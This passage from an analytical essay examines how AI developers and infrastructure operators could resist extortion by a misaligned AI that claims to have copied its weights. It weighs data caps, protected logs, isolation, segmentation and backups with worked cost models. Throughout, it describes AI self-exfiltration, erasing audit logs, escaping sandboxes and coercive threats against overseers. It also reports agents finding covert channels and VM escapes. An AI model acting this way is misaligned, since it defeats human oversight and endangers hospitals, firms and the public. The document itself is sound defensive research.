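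Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical cap on the data leaving a *weight enclave*, the isolated part of a network where machines can read the weights. Because hardware enforces the cap, it limits a theft even if nobody notices the attempt. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 1 gigabyte a day. A full copy would take 1,000 days to leave, so if an AI says it sent one out through that connection in the past month, the claim is false.

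Compression changes the answer, as it did for leaks through a model's replies. The table uses the same two compression ratios.

| Size of a usable copy | Time to leave at 1 GB a day | Share that could leave in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (full size) | 1,000 days | 3% |
| 62.5 GB (one-sixteenth) | 62.5 days | 48% |
| 10 GB (one-hundredth) | 10 days | All of it, three times over |

The developer would have to lower the cap to 10 megabytes a day to make even the smallest copy take 1,000 days. At four bytes per token, that is about 2.5 million tokens a day, which might be enough for a team reading a model's research results but not for a public service. Even 1 gigabyte a day is only a thousandth of the traffic in the earlier example of a busy service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers and summarizing results inside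 the enclave.

A developer can also combine the cap with replaying the model's answers. If replaying leaves an attacker only 0.5 per cent of the traffic, the attacker can use 5 megabytes of each day's gigabyte, and the smallest copy would take 2,000 days.

Someone who already had an earlier version of the weights might need to steal only the changes, which could be much smaller than the full file. The cap on outbound data also has to apply to the total across all exits. If a lab had ten enclaves that could each send out one gigabyte a day, a thief could split a one-terabyte weight file among them and finish in 100 days. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can respond.

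The cap doesn't limit data that leaves on disks. Under the draft standard, a lab would use encrypted disks for transfers too large for the cap, so it would also need a record of every disk that left. Some secrets are also too small for any useful cap to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can give away some of the techniques used to build a model.

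### Why the records must come first

A developer that caps outgoing data on the day it receives a threat learns only how much data could have left since then. If the model was 90 days old and its servers had been sending out 1,000 gigabytes a day, enough for one full copy, as many as 90 copies could already have left.

Attestation has the same problem. If the developer calculates the approved measurement after the AI has worked on the software, the measurement may describe a version the AI altered, in which case every machine running that version will pass. An inventory compiled after the threat may also depend on a database that the AI could edit.

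Suppose a developer puts the chance that a copy of the weights exists at 5 per cent, and the developer's logs would reveal a copy 95 per cent of the time. If the AI could never have altered the logs, finding no sign of a copy in them lowers that chance to about 0.26 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI with a copy erased the evidence from the logs, the same result lowers it only to about 1.7 per cent. With the loss and assurance gap used for the payments company, the refusal limit is about $10.5 million in the first case and $69 million in the second.

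Starting late is better than doing nothing, because a cap can stop an AI from making a false claim true while people decide how to respond. But an AI that knows which records exist can claim something they don't cover, such as that a copy was made the week before logging began. The developer could keep the gaps secret, but this would make it harder to convince a hospital or a government that the records are reliable, so it would do better to have few gaps and disclose them.

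### How far developers had gone by late 2026

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a lab could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable hacking organizations, in most of their standard operations |
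| SL5 | The same organizations, in most of their top-priority operations |

At Security Level 5 (SL5), a lab might face an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues was still a preliminary draft in March 2026, and their task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it.

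A high security level would not by itself refute an AI's threat. The levels mainly describe human attackers, whereas a misaligned AI may start inside the lab with permission to use many of its systems. The draft mentions models that might try to copy themselves but leaves measures specific to them for later versions. It says many of the defenses against state attackers should also work against such models.

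On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines built around *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, and recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model by staff or customers.

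OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the proposal would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but didn't know whether it would be enough.

The need for better containment was already clear from an incident on 20 September, when a misconfigured service gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring caught the access within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would have limited outgoing data to about 100 megabytes in that time, whether or not the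 alarm worked.

In October OpenAI announced that it was training its most advanced models without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. It had set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that these agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without alerting its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice. The agents did find a hidden channel for communicating with each other and ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI now includes such tests in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

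This isolation is incomplete. Diario TI notes that running and monitoring the experiments requires some outside connections, and that outside evaluators hadn't verified all the fixes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the Hugging Face breach showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI's decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so the people who judge a safety case still mostly belong to the organization that wrote it.

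Embedded outside evaluators could help with this. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

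The terms limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the same blogger, thezvi, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge.

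The four evaluators have different focuses, and Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. If Apollo confirmed that models hadn't tried to work against OpenAI during internal use, a claim that the weights had been copied would be less plausible. Checking the inventory of the weights and the records of outgoing traffic would give more direct evidence. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that labs locked their systems down quickly after that summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up.

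### Cost and lost usefulness

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them. He questioned whether the added safety would justify this burden for a company acting alone. The draft SL5 standard would partly ease the burden by letting staff work from distant offices over encrypted links, but those offices would need the same physical protection as the data center, with no phones or other wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough against state hackers.

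They also admit that their cap might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Monitoring costs money too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new system adds 20 per cent to the computing it monitors. At that rate, a company spending $1 billion a year on monitored computing would pay about $200 million more.

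Resisting extortion wouldn't by itself justify such sums. Suppose protected records reduce an AI's leverage from $200 million to about $10 million, and the developer expects one serious threat every 20 years. The records then save the developer at most about $9.5 million a year. That would probably pay for an inventory and a separate log server, but not for an air gap (complete separation from outside networks). The main justification for an air gap would have to be the thefts and break-ins it would prevent.

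A developer loses the least by isolating a model during training. OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But customers want agents that can use real websites, so a developer gives up much of the isolation when it releases a model. Good records from training would still help the developer answer a later threat, because it would need to account only for what had left its systems since the release.

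## Designing systems on the assumption of a breach

Protected records help a defender find out whether a threat is real, and *assume-breach design* makes the answer matter less. The defender builds its systems to limit harm and recover even if an intruder is already inside, so it can refuse a demand without first working out whether the AI is bluffing.

In the earlier cost comparison, these measures change the loss *L*, a precaution's cost *K*, or the share *e* of the expected loss that the precaution removes.

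| Measure | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Divides a network so that access to one part doesn't give access to the rest | Lowers *L* |
| Rehearsed rebuilding | Makes replacing the systems quicker and cheaper | Lowers *K* |
| Isolated or manual operation | Keeps essential services going while disconnected | Lowers *K* |
| Short-lived credentials | Stop a stolen password from working after the rebuild | Raise *e* |
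| Offline backups | Give the rebuild a clean starting point | Raise *e* |

Some of them also make break-ins harder, which would lower *p*, but they are useful even if *p* stays the same.

### Checking every request

Companies used to concentrate on guarding the edge of their networks, so an intruder who got in could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the American standards agency NIST, describes an alternative called *zero trust*, in which an organization assumes that an attacker is present and treats its own network as no safer than anyone else's. Each request to use data or a machine goes through a checkpoint, where the organization considers who is asking, what device they are using, and whether they need access.

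NIST compares the area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security mixes freely. It advises making such areas as small as possible. The payments company might divide its account records among five systems of equal value, each behind its own checkpoint. An AI with access to one system could then corrupt only a fifth of the records, and *L* would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion.

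The AI could still claim to be in all five segments. For that to be true, it would need five break-ins, or one break-in to something that all five share, such as the service that manages logins. If one in ten real footholds included that service, the average loss would be $2.8 billion rather than $2 billion. NIST's list of threats to zero trust includes subversion of the checkpoint's decisions and the use of "non-person entities" to administer zero trust systems. A company that lets an AI agent manage access permissions may be giving it the control it needs to bypass the segmentation.

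### Old passwords and old backups

A stolen password or key can let an intruder back into a rebuilt system, and secrets like the 956 that OpenAI's agents read are slow to replace by hand. If credentials expire within a day, one that an AI copied last month no longer works. An intruder with the key used to issue credentials could still make new ones, as some of OpenAI's agents did, so the company has to protect that key separately and replace it during a rebuild.

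Backups have a similar weakness. Fang and colleagues point out that people often keep them on network drives, which almost all ransomware encrypts. The shipping company Maersk kept several synchronized copies of the directory that controlled its logins, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Maersk used that copy to help rebuild its network and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

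An offline backup may be compromised too, because the intruder may have arrived before it was made. If a company keeps backups for 90 days and the AI got in six months ago, every backup may contain the foothold. Keeping some older copies helps. The company can also reinstall programs from their makers' originals and take only its data from the backup. Data is harder to check, since an AI that had been altering balances for months would have left errors in every recent copy. The payments company would need to compare its records with those of other banks.

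### Three months without a connection

Governments have started asking infrastructure operators to prepare for intruders they can't remove. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) recommends that operators be able to cut vital control systems off from the internet, office networks and suppliers for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA launched an American version in May 2026. Its goal is safe operation "for weeks to months while isolated", according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*.

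POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* reports that CISA tells utilities to assume that, in a conflict, intruders will already have some access to their control networks. The aim is for utilities to keep supplying customers while disconnected. Utilities decide which customers have priority, such as military bases and lifeline services, and how much service those customers need. *K* is therefore lower than for a complete shutdown but not zero, because other customers may get less service or none.

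Both agencies are mainly concerned with hostile states, but the ability to run in isolation would also reduce the pressure of an AI's deadline. In the opening example, the engineers had two days for a search that would take a month. An operator that can run disconnected for three months has time to finish such a search, provided the AI can act only by sending commands from outside.

A program already inside a system could still act on a timer after the system is isolated. The Australian guide therefore also recommends that operators prove they can completely rebuild vital systems. Its reasons include harmful actions that "trigger after isolation occurs" and low confidence that staff have evicted the intruder. Operators should keep tested offline backups of their device software and settings, and store spare equipment where they can reach it quickly.

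An organization can disconnect its systems in stages. A guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners describes a plan for a fictitious electricity company. The company first blocks remote workers from the control network, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between the control network and other systems, then the less important links to other control networks. It completely isolates the vital systems only in the last step.

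The early steps may be cheap enough to take as soon as a threat arrives. If refusing has an expected cost of $60 million, a step that reduces that by a tenth is worth taking if it costs less than $6 million. The joint guide also recommends deciding in advance what should trigger each step, so managers don't have to devise a plan after receiving the AI's message.

Operators may discover hidden dependencies only when they disconnect. A control network may depend on the office network for logins, accurate time or backups, and POWER notes that restoring a system may require a licensing server elsewhere. The joint guide therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them can miss a dependency. It also recommends keeping the plan on paper, which an intruder can't alter or delete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given businesses similar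 advice, according to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*.

It is too early to say how many operators could meet the target. In September 2026 CISA was still assessing organizations' ability to isolate and recover, and was preparing guidance on recovery. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at the agency, as saying of such plans that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that discussion exercises were due to start in mid-October. Talking through a shutdown wouldn't reveal every missing connection, though.

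Defenders can keep searching for intruders while preparing for one they haven't detected. CISA's latest strategy calls for both removing intruders' footholds and keeping essential services running during attacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

### The payments company after the changes

Suppose the payments company cuts *L* from $10 billion to $2 billion through segmentation, and *K* from $400 million to $50 million by rehearsing its rebuild. The other values stay at *p* = 5 per cent, *r* = 0.6, *s* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9.

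The refusal limit, *p*(*r* − *s*)*L*, is now 0.05 × 0.4 × $2 billion, or $40 million. It was $200 million before.

The precaution limit is *K* + *pL*[(1 − *e*)*r* − *s*]. Here *K* is $50 million, *pL* is $100 million, and the term in brackets is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.2, or −0.14, so the limit falls from $330 million to $36 million. This reduces the AI's leverage from $200 million to $36 million.

Refusing now has an expected cost of $60 million. Rebuilding costs $56 million, including $6 million for the remaining risk. Conceding costs *C* plus $20 million.

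The next table shows the effect of each change separately. The last column assumes a one in three chance that the rebuild achieves nothing, because the backups contain the foothold or a stolen credential still works. This lowers *e* from 0.9 to 0.6.

| *L* | *K* | Expected cost without conceding | AI's leverage | Leverage if *e* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $400 million | $300 million | $200 million | $200 million |
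| $10 billion | $50 million | $80 million | $0 | $70 million |
| $2 billion | $400 million | $60 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| $2 billion | $50 million | $56 million | $36 million | $40 million |

The AI has no leverage if the company only makes the rebuild cheaper, but it has $36 million of leverage if the company also segments its network. Segmentation leaves the company with less to lose, so it gains less from rebuilding, and a small concession can again be the cheapest response. The company is still better off with segmentation, because its expected cost without conceding falls from $80 million to $56 million. Segmentation also protects the company if the rebuild fails. Doubt about backups and credentials raises the AI's leverage from nothing to $70 million without segmentation, but only from $36 million to $40 million with it.

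Knowing whether the foothold is real also becomes less valuable. Originally, a company that had ruled out conceding could justify paying up to $250 million to find out for certain, because it would rebuild if the foothold was real and do nothing if it wasn't. After the changes, that knowledge is worth $47.5 million.

Proving its access would also gain the AI less than before. In the bluffing game, the company could rationally meet a $1 billion demand if it thought a foothold likely enough. Now (*r* − *s*)*L* is only $800 million, so the company should refuse that demand even if the AI proved its access.

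### Whether victims with backups refuse

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) presents a game-theoretic model in which victims become less likely to pay when restoring their systems costs meaningfully less than the ransom. Surveys only partly support this.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the source of the 48 per cent payment rate given earlier, covers 2,158 organizations in 17 countries that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Each had 100 to 5,000 employees. Attackers had encrypted data at 1,214 of them, and the payment rates are for this group. The table also uses Sophos' UK and U.S. reports, *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026).

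| Victims with encrypted data | Used backups, 2025 | Used backups, 2026 | Paid, 2025 | Paid, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 countries | 54% | 66% | 49% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 78% | 54% | 18% |
| United States | 43% | 60% | 53% | 56% |

British victims used backups twice as often as the year before and paid a third as often. American victims also used backups more, but paid slightly more often. Something other than backups must explain at least part of the difference. The median demand was $2.5 million in Britain and $1 million in the United States, so British victims may have had more reason to refuse.

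At least 16 per cent of victims must have both used backups and paid, since 2 per cent of victims in the full survey recovered nothing. Backups don't get stolen data back, and restoring from them can be slow, which is partly why Colonial Pipeline paid despite having good ones.

Recovery often takes longer than an AI's deadline might allow. In Sophos' 2025 survey of 3,400 organizations, 53 per cent of victims fully recovered within a week, up from 35 per cent the year before, according to SC Media's *Ransomware report*. THISDAY's *50% of Global Companies Opt to Pay Ransom to Retrieve Data* (2025) adds that 18 per cent took more than a month, down from 34 per cent. The average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, was $1.7 million in the 2026 survey. These victims mostly knew what the attackers had damaged. Rebuilding everything because of a foothold nobody can find would probably take longer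 and cost more.

After ransomware struck the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company ran some plants by hand, restored its systems from backups and paid the attackers nothing. The attack still cost it roughly $70 million. This is the best-known case of a company relying on manual operation to refuse a ransom, partly because Norsk Hydro spoke openly about the attack. It therefore shows that refusal is possible but not how often it works.

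### Planning as if a copy exists

Making systems cheaper to rebuild doesn't help much against a copy of the weights, which is why the AI kept its $200 million of leverage in the earlier example. The official guidance covers networks the defender controls. To extend it to a copied model, the developer has to plan as if a copy exists and reduce what that copy could do.

The developer can start by revoking every credential the model might have read, including those for customers' systems where it worked as an agent. The copy may have these credentials, but it won't have their replacements just because it is a copy.

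The developer can then warn computing providers, which can look for unexplained use of many high-end chips at once and for customers whose identity they can't confirm. It could also give them a digital fingerprint of the weights, although this would miss a compressed or retrained version. It should warn ordinary companies with large servers too, since human hackers have already installed models on servers they broke into.

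Hardening likely targets may be the most useful step, because it lowers *L* whether the attacker is a copy, a human accomplice or an unrelated gang. In the opening example, the hospital network could make and test an offline backup of its records before Friday. If the AI hasn't named a target, the developer might begin with organizations where the model has worked, since a copy would know most about them.

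The developer still has the original model, so with a target's permission it could run the model in isolation to see which weaknesses it finds in the target's systems. A copy would probably find many of the same ones. But a misaligned model might withhold the weakness most useful to it, so human testers and other models should look as well.

Suppose these measures cost $60 million and remove 60 per cent of the expected loss. With the original *L* of $10 billion, the precaution limit is $60 million + $500 million × (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2), or $80 million, so the AI's leverage falls from $200 million to $80 million. If the measures remove only 30 per cent of the expected loss, it falls only to $170 million.

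Watching for a copy, unlike a rebuild, has no obvious end. If the same 60 per cent reduction cost $60 million a year for three years, the AI's leverage would be back at $200 million. The developer should therefore prefer lasting measures, such as better backups at the hospital, to ones that depend on people staying alert for a copy that may not exist.

### Operators who can't afford it

The changes at the payments company reduce the expected cost of an AI's threat from $300 million to $56 million. If the company expects one such threat every 20 years, that $244 million saving is worth about $12 million a year. Dividing an old network into five parts could easily cost more, but the same work also helps against ransomware gangs and, according to the original Australian guide, prepares operators for bad weather and safety incidents.

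NIST says organizations can adopt zero trust gradually, and expects most to combine it with older defenses while they do. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example designs that NIST developed with 24 collaborators and that organizations may choose to adopt. These designs are of limited help to an operator with nobody to implement them. In Sophos' 2026 survey, organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34 per cent of attacks before any encryption or extortion, while those with more than 3,000 stopped 46 per cent. The survey did not cover organizations with fewer than 100 employees.

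Some operators can't fully isolate their systems at any reasonable price. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, says in *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* that complete physical isolation at every site isn't feasible for many of them. Their pumps and reservoirs may be many miles apart and rely on a telephone company's lines. The guide from CISA and its partners advises such operators to encrypt those links using separate devices, strengthen the boundary of the control network and be ready to rebuild quickly.

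Isolation also creates risks. The joint guide warns that isolated software may miss security updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff will carry data in on removable drives that may contain malicious code. An operator that stays disconnected for three months because of a bluff would take on these risks without any benefit, which is another reason to disconnect in stages.

American operators don't have to do this work, since CISA's guidance isn't binding, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The law firm thinks operators will find the guidance hard to ignore after an incident, though. CISA may also struggle to help everyone who asks. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts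 in October 2026.

A developer might therefore benefit from helping to pay for the defenses of its AI's likely targets. In the opening example, the hospital network has the most to lose, but the AI is asking the developer to postpone the shutdown. If a tested offline copy of the hospital's records would cost $1 million, the developer could pay for it before any threat arrived, and would then have much less reason to concede.
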